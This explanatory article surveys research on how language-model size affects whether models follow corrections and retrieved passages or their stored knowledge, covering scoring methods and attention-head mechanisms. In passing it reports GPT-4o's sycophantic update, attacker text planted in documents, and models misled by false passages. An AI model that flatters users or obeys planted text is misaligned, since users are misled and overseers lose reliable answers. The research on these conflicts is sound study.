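# How model scale affects the use of corrections and source passages by language models

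## What a model has learned, what it is told, and what counts as scale

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions using what it learned in training and the text in its prompt. Besides the question, the prompt may contain a document, a definition, a search result or a user's correction. Most of the time the two sources agree, or only one is relevant. When they disagree, the answer depends on which one the model follows, and a larger model may not handle this better than a smaller one.

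Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022 and remained champions until July 19, 2026, when Spain beat them in the final, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). A model that finished training before that day has processed many texts that call Argentina the champions and none that report Spain's win. Suppose a user writes "Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final" at the top of a prompt and asks who the champions are. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a study of 31 models, uses this example to explain why a model should usually follow the prompt over what it learned in training, because facts change after training ends.

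Many models were in this position last July. Developers train a model on data up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that a model's answers do not include later events unless a tool such as web search supplies them. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a compilation on a personal website, lists cutoffs of December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, January 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and January 2025 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in May 2026.

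*Stored knowledge* is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Papers often call it parametric knowledge or memory. *Supplied context* is any text in the prompt. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the two give different answers. Some researchers also use the term for retrieved documents that contradict each other and for stored knowledge that contradicts itself. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) identifies changing facts as a likely cause of self-contradiction, because the training text contains more than one version of them. For example, old articles describe Germany and France as the current football world champions.

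### How weights and prompt produce an answer

A language model estimates what text comes next. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the steps. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, usually between 10 and 100. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, so the numbers for "champions" can come to reflect the "Spain" that appeared earlier in the prompt. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

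The probability of a whole answer, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor on the right depends on both the weights and the prompt. No component is designed to look up the stored answer, compare it with the prompt and choose between them. Training can still produce something like a single control over which source the model favors. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in a model's internal state that they could use to shift its answers toward the prompt or toward stored knowledge. How strongly a model favors one source over the other is therefore partly separate from how much it has stored and how well it processes a passage.

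Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so a correction works only while it remains in the prompt. In a new conversation, the model starts from Argentina again unless software puts the correction back.

Retrieval-augmented generation automates this. Software searches the web or a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and places them before the question in the prompt, and the model then answers. An organization can update the documents without retraining the model. But the model gets no new text if the software doesn't run a search. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened, though a search would have found the news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* recounts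 that Wired attributed such errors to the knowledge cutoff.

Google's Gemini 3 failed in a different way. Its training data ran only through 2024. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it in November 2025 and told it the date, but according to Storyboard18 it kept answering that the year was 2024, even when he offered evidence. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date after it gained access to real-time information. This was one conversation with one model, but the correct information was in the prompt and the model did not use it. Experiments on knowledge conflicts try to measure this kind of failure.

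### What "larger" can mean

People call one model bigger or more capable than another on at least four different grounds, and each could affect the use of context differently.

The simplest measure of scale is the number of parameters, or weights. Chang and Bergen put the usual range in 2023 at 100 million to 500 billion. Another measure is training compute, the amount of arithmetic done in training. It grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on a very large amount of text can have used more compute than a larger model. The four families of open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested show how much the two measures can differ.

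| Family | Parameters | Training text | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Undisclosed | Base |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 160 million to 12 billion | 300 billion tokens | Base |
| Ministral-3 (Mistral) | 3 to 14 billion | 1 to 3 trillion tokens (reported) | Base, instruct, reasoning |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 0.6 to 32 billion | 36 trillion tokens (reported) | Base (up to 14 billion), post-trained |

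On these figures, the smallest Qwen3 model took about six times as much compute to train as the largest Pythia model but has a twentieth of the parameters. Which model is larger therefore depends on whether scale is measured by compute or by parameters.

A new model generation may differ from the last in parameter count, training text, cutoff and everything that follows the first stage of training, and companies often disclose few of these changes. A different cutoff alone can spoil a comparison. A model whose training data run past July 2026 may have already learned that Spain is the champion, so the World Cup prompt that conflicts with what its predecessor learned would not conflict with what it learned. The new model may therefore answer "Spain" more often without being any better at using what users tell it.

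Many recent models also reason before answering by writing intermediate text, which becomes part of the context for every token that follows. A model can write that the prompt reports an event later than its training data, and that text then influences the answer. Any gain comes from extra computation during use, with the weights unchanged. Fouilhé and colleagues limited every answer to ten tokens to treat all 31 models alike, so their results for the reasoning versions of Ministral-3 describe those models without reasoning.

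An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of parameter count needs models that differ in as little else as possible. Pythia comes close, because every model in the family was trained on 300 billion tokens. The Qwen3 base models also share a reported total of training tokens. Compute still rises with size in both families, since a larger network does more arithmetic per token. Such families are uncommon because, as Chang and Bergen note, developers who want the best model for a given budget increase the training text roughly in step with the parameters.

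Comparisons of model size should also hold post-training fixed. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, to produce answers that human raters prefer, or to reason. This can greatly change how much a model relies on the prompt rather than on its memory, even when its size stays the same. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave the stored answer 20.9 percentage points more often than the base versions did, while post-trained versions of Qwen3 gave it 12.7 points less often than their base versions. Comparing a small base model with a large instruct model therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of post-training.

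The cleanest evidence comes from small models. Fouilhé and colleagues needed access to the probabilities inside each model, so they could use only open models, and for practical reasons they limited the size to 32 billion parameters. Results from such families of small models are good evidence about a mechanism but weaker evidence about the strongest commercial systems of late 2026.

### Two opposed expectations

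There is a good argument that larger models should use supplied context more, and an equally good one that they should use it less.

The argument that larger models should use true corrections more often is that they extract more of what a passage states. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and counted how often they preferred London to Warsaw. They then changed the first sentence to say that the capital is *not* London, which should lead a model that processes the sentence's meaning to stop preferring London. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, hardly changed its answers. The effect grew with model size, and the share of answers for London fell by 42 percentage points in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smallest model had been responding to something cruder than the statement's meaning,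 perhaps just the presence of a city's name.

Larger models may make less use of corrections and source passages because they remember more facts, so the prompt more often has to override an answer the model already has. Fouilhé and colleagues asked each model for capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, who wrote particular books, and the founders and headquarters of companies, with nothing in the prompt to contradict the right answer. Accuracy rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 base models.

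A small model can appear to defer to its prompt because it has learned nothing that contradicts it. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly when asked directly. When such a model repeats a false author from its prompt, there is little or no conflict with what it has learned, so the answer does not show that it gives sources priority.

A formula from probability theory helps to keep the two arguments apart. For an ideal reasoner choosing between Spain and Argentina,

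log [P(Spain | passage) / P(Argentina | passage)] = log [P(Spain) / P(Argentina)] + log [P(passage | Spain) / P(passage | Argentina)]

The first term on the right is what the reasoner believed beforehand, which here favors Argentina. The last term is the weight of the passage, meaning how much more likely someone would be to write it if Spain had won than if Argentina had. Language models may not calculate anything like this, but the equation shows why neither argument settles the matter. Greater size may strengthen the prior belief and may also increase the weight of the passage. The answer depends on the sign of the sum, which general reasoning about size cannot determine.

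More knowledge can also give a reader reason to accept a passage. A well-informed reader would doubt a sentence that called London the capital of Poland, because Warsaw has been the capital for a long time. The same reader could accept a sentence that called Spain the world football champion, because the title is contested every four years. If larger models learn how often facts change as well as the facts themselves, they might become less likely to accept new claims about capitals and more likely to accept new claims about football champions. An experiment that used only capitals would miss the second effect. Experiments would have to test whether larger models behave this way, and researchers have found tasks on which performance gets worse as models grow, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

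### When the prompt should win

An answer taken from the prompt is a success in the World Cup case, but in the case of Poland and London it is an error unless the user has asked the model to play along.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, says that Claude should weigh documents and search results by their reliability. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be skeptical of low-quality websites. It should also admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user may therefore write "assume for this puzzle that London is the capital of Poland" and expect answers that follow from it, but a false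 sentence in a web page should not have the same effect. Both documents describe aims, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully meet its own.

A model should follow a true correction or an authoritative source even when it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. It should resist a false one, including text that an attacker has planted in a document. When the source does not settle the question, the model should report that. Suppose a retrieved article states that Spain and Argentina reached the 2026 final but went to press before kickoff. The model should reply that the article does not give the result, because "Argentina" would be a guess from memory and "Spain" would be correct only by luck.

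Recent models have failed by deferring too readily to users and passages, as well as by resisting them. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree with users), against the company's own specification. Passages can also mislead models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for stored knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt included a highly plausible conflicting passage. If answers were scored only by whether they match the context, this drop would count as an improvement.

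Much of the research nevertheless relies on false statements like the one about Poland, because they make it easy to see which source an answer came from. The memorization ratio, a common score in this work, measures how often a model answers from stored knowledge instead of the passage. It doesn't measure whether the model should have done so, which depends on which source was right and what the user had asked for.

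## How use of supplied context is measured

Experiments with false statements like the one about Poland are cheap to run and easy to automate, but their scores are easy to misread, especially when comparing models of different sizes.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

The procedure for editing passages goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In its usual form it has five steps:

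1. Ask the model a question without any passage, such as whom the United States fought in the First World War.
2. Keep the question only if the model answers correctly (Germany).
3. Take a passage that contains the answer and replace every mention of it with another name of the same type, so that the United States now declares war on Taiwan.
4. Ask again with this counterfactual passage in the prompt.
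5. Sort the reply into *original* (Germany), *substitute* (Taiwan) or *other* (anything else).

Longpre and colleagues instead kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the unedited passage in the prompt. A model can pass that test by copying "Germany" from the passage, so it may have no stored answer to override when "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" in the passage. Asking the question without the passage is a better check that a conflict exists, though a model can still guess correctly.

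Researchers often summarize the replies with the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of original answers and p_s is the share of substitutes. The formula excludes "other" replies, which can be most of a model's replies. The counts below are invented for two models that each answered 1,000 questions.

| Invented example | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio |
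|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 300 | 600 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 300 | 650 | 50 | 0.32 |

Model B gave the passage's answer more than twice as often as model A, and most of A's replies matched neither source. Yet by the ratio alone, B makes less use of passages than A. If B were the larger model, the ratio would suggest that increasing its size had made it more resistant to passages, even though it had also become much better at finding answers in text.

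The simplest remedy is to publish the shares of replies that follow the passage, keep the stored answer, or do neither. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* adds a useful check by counting the "neither" replies first as keeping the stored answer and then as following the passage, to see whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

Some replies are also wrongly scored as "other". Of the 40 "other" replies that Longpre and colleagues examined, 47.5% gave an answer that appeared nowhere in the passage and 17.5% gave an unrelated phrase from it. Another 20% gave the original or substitute answer in a form that their exact-match scoring rejected, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

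### Scoring text or probabilities

A program can have the model write an answer and then search that answer for the two names. The output is close to what a user would see, but the matching is error-prone. A reply such as "The text says London, but the capital is Warsaw" contains both names, and a length limit can cut off a reply before it reaches the answer.

The alternative is to compare the probabilities of candidate answers without having the model write one. For the prompt that calls London the capital of Poland, the program computes log P(London | prompt) and log P(Warsaw | prompt) by summing the log probabilities of the tokens in each name. The name with the higher total counts as the model's choice. Each extra token can only lower the total, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Some researchers divide by the number of tokens to correct for this.

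Comparing the log-probabilities of two answers, such as London and Warsaw, counts a model as choosing one of them even if it would have written "Kraków". Fouilhé and colleagues scored their models both this way and by their written replies. The two methods agreed closely on how often a model gave the stored answer (correlation about 0.98) but less closely on how often it gave the passage's answer (about 0.73), mainly because written replies sometimes contained a third answer.

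A forced choice can also make a model seem to know more than it does. The Pythia models that named no book authors correctly still preferred the right author to a random wrong one at least half the time, though guessing at random would also be right half the time. The comparison also leaves out any reasoning that a model would have written before answering.

### Measuring how far the probabilities move

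A passage can affect a model without changing its answer. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to Argentina being world champion and 5% to Spain, and a news report changes these to 60% and 40%. The model still answers "Argentina", so the report has no effect on the memorization ratio.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that register such shifts. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

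ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a, and p(a | q) is the baseline, formally the model's answer probabilities averaged over contexts. A score of zero means that the context did not change the answer probabilities from the baseline. With the starting probabilities as the baseline, the score for the invented World Cup figures is 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.95), or about 0.56.

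The susceptibility score averages persuasion over many contexts:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q)

One of the two newer scores measures how easily text in the prompt can shift a model's answers about a particular person, place or thing. The other applies to a single passage. The memorization ratio is usually one number for a whole model and covers only passages that contradict the model's stored answer. The newer scores also work when a passage agrees with that answer, or when the subject is made up and the model has no stored answer.

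Du and colleagues used this last property to study the effect of model size. They tested six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of fact. For each kind, they used 50 real names, 50 invented names and 600 short contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about invented names were significantly more susceptible to context than answers about real ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were also more persuasive than contexts that did not, again by a wider margin in larger models. The larger models therefore distinguished more sharply between subjects they had learned about and subjects they had not, and between relevant and irrelevant text, rather than simply being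 more or less open to context.

The scores have a serious weakness, though, because they don't show which answer the model moved toward. If the report of Spain's win had instead moved 35 percentage points of probability from Argentina to France, and France had started at 5%, the persuasion score would still be 0.56. On yes-or-no questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than the others for only 34% of the kinds of fact, compared with 59% on open questions. To save computation, Du and colleagues also approximated the model's answer by its next token, so the scores can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token.

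Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a score with a direction. The model judges a claim as True, False or None (not enough evidence), without a piece of evidence and then with it. For each label t, the score expresses the change in probability as a fraction of the largest change possible:

Δ(t) = [P(t | claim, evidence) − P(t | claim)] / [1 − P(t | claim)] if the probability rises

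Δ(t) = [P(t | claim, evidence) − P(t | claim)] / P(t | claim) if it falls

A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible rise. The accumulated context usage (ACU) score is the average of the values for the three labels, after reversing the sign for the two labels that the evidence doesn't support. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

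Tests that use doctored passages can give a misleading picture of how models use context. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, often moved away from refuting evidence in two synthetic datasets. They rarely did so in DRUID, a collection of 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, mostly text retrieved from the web. Conflicts were also less common in DRUID, where supporting evidence contradicted Llama's own verdict in 58% of cases, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a popular set of edited one-sentence facts. About half of the DRUID evidence had no clear stance or did not settle the claim, a situation that the substitution procedure leaves out.

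### Normalized Context Utilization

When a model answers correctly with a passage in its prompt, it may have read the answer or remembered it. Barak Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, tries to separate the two by measuring how much of a model's uncertainty about the true answer the passage removes. For an answer of k tokens,

S_prior = −(1/k) × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | earlier answer tokens, question)

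S_post is the same quantity with the passage in the prompt. The score is

NCU = max[0, min(1, (S_prior − S_post) / (S_prior + ε))]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the average token probability (a geometric mean) rises from 10% to 80%, NCU is about 0.90.

One study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all from 2024, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In the conflict condition, software replaced the true answer in the passage with a made-up name.

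| Model | No passage | True passage | Conflict | NCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% | 34.9% | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.9% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.9% | 91.8% | 42.5% | 0.868 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 47.1% | 0.777 |

From these results, Or concludes that small models extract facts from passages at least as well as large ones, and that reliance on stored knowledge increases with scale and with the training of commercial models. The first conclusion has some support within the Qwen family, where the smallest model did best with a true passage, but the second calls for more caution.

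According to Or, the 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini in the conflict column is the share of cases in which the model fell back on stored knowledge. The column therefore measures how often a model gives the original, true answer, and a lower number means that the false passage had more influence. For the two smaller Qwen models, Or puts adherence to the passage at roughly 65 to 67%, which is 100 minus their figures in the column. Not all of that remainder is adherence, because it also includes replies that would count as "other" under the substitution procedure.

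A "success" is any case where the average token probability of the true answer exceeds 0.05, even if the model gives a different answer. A model could put 90% on the made-up name and 6% on the true one and still count as having overridden the passage. Longer answers can pass with an even lower overall probability. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 6% each passes, although the whole answer has a probability of only 0.36%. This low threshold may be why the 1.5B model scores slightly higher without a passage than the 7B model does.

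The conflict test also includes questions whose answers the model did not know. Dividing the conflict column by the no-passage column roughly corrects for this and gives 65% for the 1.5B model, 64% for the 7B, and 76% for both the 72B and GPT-4o-mini. The corrected figures still rise between 7B and 72B, but GPT-4o-mini no longer appears more likely than the 72B to keep its own answer when the passage contradicts it.

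The NCU score has a related problem, which is that a model can score lower despite being surer of the right answer both before and after it sees the passage. A model that goes from 90% to 95% on the right answer scores about 0.51, while one that goes from 10% to 80% scores 0.90, because the first model had less to gain. GPT-4o-mini had the best results without a passage and the lowest NCU, and the formula alone could explain part of that low score. If the score isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1, it becomes unusable for confident models, since a slip from 99.9% to 99% gives about −9. GPT-4o-mini's average without these limits was −7,779, which Or attributes to division by a starting uncertainty close to zero.

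The experiment cut every output at five tokens, so it covers short factual answers without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini belongs to a different family, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size or training data, so it can't be added to the Qwen models as a fourth size. Across the three Qwen models, the conflict figure is flat from 1.5B to 7B and about nine points higher at 72B. Or also concedes that a large model might recognize that the names are made up, in which case rejecting them would be good judgment.

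### Real documents that correct wrong answers

The substitution procedure tests whether a false passage can override a model's correct answer. Users of retrieval-augmented generation usually want a true document to override a wrong or outdated answer. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this second case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*.

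In one study, researchers asked each model the questions from six datasets without a passage and discarded every question it got right. They then used a second model to discard answers that were too broad or otherwise compatible with the document, because these did not conflict with it. They asked the remaining questions again with the genuine document in the prompt, and classified each reply as a correct update, a retained wrong answer, or an incorrect update, meaning a new answer that was also wrong.

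The models, from 2023 and early 2024, were Meta's Llama2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They rarely kept their wrong answers. Averaged over the datasets, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases and updated correctly in 77.0%. The figures were 2.2% and 77.4% for Mixtral, and 3.5% and 80.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Incorrect updates made up about a fifth of the Llama2-7B and Mixtral replies, but many of these were not misreadings. A manual check of 100 such Mixtral replies found that 42 had the wrong format and 23 were right, either because the question had more than one correct answer or because the dataset's answer was wrong. When Kortukov and colleagues dropped their filter and required an exact match, Llama2-7B appeared to retain 2.1% to 9.2% of its answers, depending on the dataset, instead of 0.4% to 3.4%. For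 example, if the model replied "Napoleon's" where the key had "Napoleon", exact matching counted the reply as a wrong belief and then counted the model as failing to change it.

When a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. In one case, the model's stored answer was that Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the document said that Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé as a guest. Llama2-7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the document contained it. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias, and they tested it by changing the text given to the model. Blanking out the wrong answer reduced retention by less than two points. Adding it after the document, under the words "Unrelated text", increased retention by an average of 7.9 points in Llama2-7B and 4.8 in Llama2-70B.

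The larger Llama was therefore less easily misled by the planted answer, although it kept slightly more wrong answers in the plain test (2.0% against 1.6%). These results are good, but the conditions were favorable because every question came with a single document that contained the right answer, which real search software can't guarantee.

### Why sizes are hard to compare

Testing each model only on facts it can recall keeps small models from appearing to favor passages just because they lack the facts, as the Pythia models did with book authors. But the models are then tested on different questions. A large model's questions will include obscure facts that a small model never learned, and if the large model is less confident about those facts, including them will make it appear more likely to follow passages.

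When the tests use real documents, larger models give fewer answers of their own that conflict with the documents, which leaves fewer conflicts to test. Kortukov and colleagues found a conflict on 54% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, for Llama2-7B, 51% for Mistral-7B and 39% for Mixtral. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the shares were 33%, 27% and 15% respectively.

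| Model | Conflicts left, of 7,785 questions | Wrong answer retained | Approximate number retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2,555 | 3.4% | 87 |
| Mistral-7B | 2,119 | 3.3% | 70 |
| Llama2-70B | 1,357 | 4.0% | 54 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,185 | 6.2% | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 766 | 12.0% | 92 |

The percentage of conflicts in which the model kept its wrong answer was more than three times as high for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for Llama2-7B. Multiplying these rates by the number of conflicts shows that the two models kept almost the same number of wrong answers, each about 1% of the dataset. The rates differ because GPT-3.5 Turbo had far fewer wrong answers to correct. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong are also likely to have ambiguous wording or mistakes in the answer key.

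One way around this is to test every model on the same facts. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) built the CounterFact questions in their benchmark, *CUB*, from facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorized, assuming that most of the other models would know them too. All 11 models in the study knew at least 70% of them. This is an improvement, but it still allows gaps in knowledge of up to 30%, and facts that every model knows will mostly be famous ones.

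CUB also shows that differences between model families can be mistaken for effects of size. Its binary score gives a model one point if it follows a relevant passage or keeps its earlier answer when the passage is irrelevant. Larger models generally did better on Natural Questions and DRUID but worse on CounterFact. To remove differences between families, Hagström and colleagues looked at the Qwen models alone. Among these, the score on conflicting CounterFact passages had almost no correlation with size (−0.01) but a negative correlation with instruction tuning, a form of post-training (−0.36).

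The wording of the question can matter more than either. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement and then asked for a country's capital. When the prompt was in question-and-answer form, the model never gave the stored answer. When the prompt ended instead with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it gave the stored answer 95% of the time. In Pythia, the gap between the most and least favorable wording grew from 23 percentage points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest, so a size trend measured with one wording may not hold for another. Giving every model identical text does not fully solve this, because chat models normally receive prompts in a special format, which the study omitted to keep the inputs equal.

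Different measures can thus rank the same models differently, because each answers a different question.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Share of substitute answers | How often does the model give the passage's answer? |
| Memorization ratio | Of the answers that match either source, how many are the stored one? |
| Persuasion score | How much does this passage change the answer probabilities, in any direction? |
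| Susceptibility score | How easily does text in the prompt shift answers about this subject? |
| ACU score | How far does evidence move the model toward the verdict it supports? |
| NCU score | How much of the model's uncertainty about the true answer does a passage remove? |
| CUB's binary score | Does the model follow relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones? |
| Correct-update rate | How often does a real document correct a wrong stored answer? |

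## Recall and copying inside the network, and how each changes with size

All of these measures use only a model's answers and their probabilities. With an open model, researchers can also read the numbers inside the network while it runs, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments have found that the network can produce an answer in two ways, by recalling it from the weights or by copying it from the prompt. Recall and copying change differently as models grow.

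### Recalling a fact

In a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the attention operation in each layer consists of *heads*, small units that each move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward part then processes every token separately and can act as a store of facts. Both add their output to the token's list of numbers, called the residual stream:

x(after the layer) = x(before) + attention output + feed-forward output

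The model computes its final probabilities from a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so if one token's logit rises by 1 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first against the second are multiplied by about 2.7.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads, names capitals. Their prompts made a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital of France. They set the output of a component to zero over a few neighboring layers and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. When the model answered "Paris" anyway, the results fit three steps:

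1. Early feed-forward blocks add information about France to the token "France".
2. Attention brings the relation ("capital of") to the last token of the prompt, and then the subject ("France").
3. Attention heads in the second half of the network extract "Paris" from the enriched token "France" and write it to the last token.

Removing the early feed-forward blocks did a lot of damage, and removing the late ones did little or none.

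### Copying an answer

When the model answers "Rome", the first two steps are the same, but in the third the heads copy the answer from the false statement. The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as a pair of heads in different layers that complete patterns of the form [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In simplified form, the earlier head records at each token which token came before it, so at "Rome" it records "is". When the model reaches "is" again, the later head uses that record to attend to "Rome" and raises the logit of "Rome".

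Induction heads work on random tokens as well as on sentences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identifies them by giving a model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the repeat, it measures how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the same token the first time. The model can't have memorized a random sequence in training, so a head that completes one must be using the prompt.

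Copying can also produce the true answer. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true and a false statement together, it chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. The model now copied that answer from the true statement instead of extracting it from the subject.

A model can also form the right answer in its earlier layers and then output a different one. *CoRect* (2026) converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer for 500 questions with knowledge conflicts. In 154 cases the right answer appeared in the middle layers and disappeared later, and in another 128 it was the top prediction until the last layer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes ignored context to copying heads that fail to retain the passage while the model writes, and to feed-forward blocks that overwrite it with stored knowledge. A larger model that extracts answers better may therefore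 still fail to output them.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues called the heads that promote the stored answer *memory heads* and those that promote the passage's answer *context heads*. If each head had one fixed function, an engineer could make a model answer from its documents by switching off the memory heads. Their experiments seemed to support this. Across eight models of up to 13 billion parameters, switching off selected heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on questions about capitals, and switching off others raised the share of passage answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

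An attention head can favor the stored answer without recalling it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and found that even the heads that favored "Apple" mainly attended to "Google". They helped the true answer by suppressing the false one. Switching off two of these heads in the smallest GPT-2 model cut its rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

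Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, later found that these heads also suppressed the true word when the prompt contained a true statement, so they work against copying in general. Strengthening them to protect a model from false passages could also make it less likely to accept a true correction.

The division of labor among heads is also weaker in a newer model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one head that strongly favored the false word, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Campregher and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Pythia 6.9B and report that heads in larger models specialize more by subject, such as geography. Neither result isolates the effect of size, since the models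 also differ in training data and design.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that influential attention heads contribute to both recall from memory and copying from the passage. They worked mainly with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and used two kinds of false context, a single sentence and a coherent paragraph with invented evidence. They ranked heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the passage's answer in the single-sentence case. Two of the top four had the opposite effect with the paragraph. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

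They also show how training could produce such a head. In a simplified two-layer transformer, a single head in the second layer handles both recall and copying, and the model gives the stored answer when

exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

Here C₂ sets how strongly the head attends to the subject, and C₄ sets how strongly it then writes the stored answer. C₁ sets how strongly the head attends to the repeated pattern, and C₃ sets how strongly it then writes the copied answer. All four numbers could increase as models grow, so the formula doesn't predict which source a larger model will favor.

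Shared heads make steering unreliable. With the false paragraph, Gemma gave the target (stored) answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but with the top ten off it was only 0.14. Changing an early layer alters what later heads receive and therefore what they do.

Their own method, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), uses only heads that have the same effect in every type of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. With the false paragraphs, JuICE raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 42.4% for Jin and colleagues' method. When used instead to favor the prompt, it raised agreement with the prompt from 45.0% to 66.2% on five other datasets. These effects are large, but the operator has to choose beforehand whether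 the model should favor its memory or the prompt, and JuICE cannot distinguish a true correction from a false one.

### What a smaller model loses first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared recall and copying by deleting weights from models of 13 to 33 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions without a passage dropped noticeably once they had removed more than about 30% of the weights. When a passage contained the answer, accuracy held up with 50 to 60% removed, or 70% if the passage contradicted what the models had learned. Smaller models trained from scratch showed a similar pattern.

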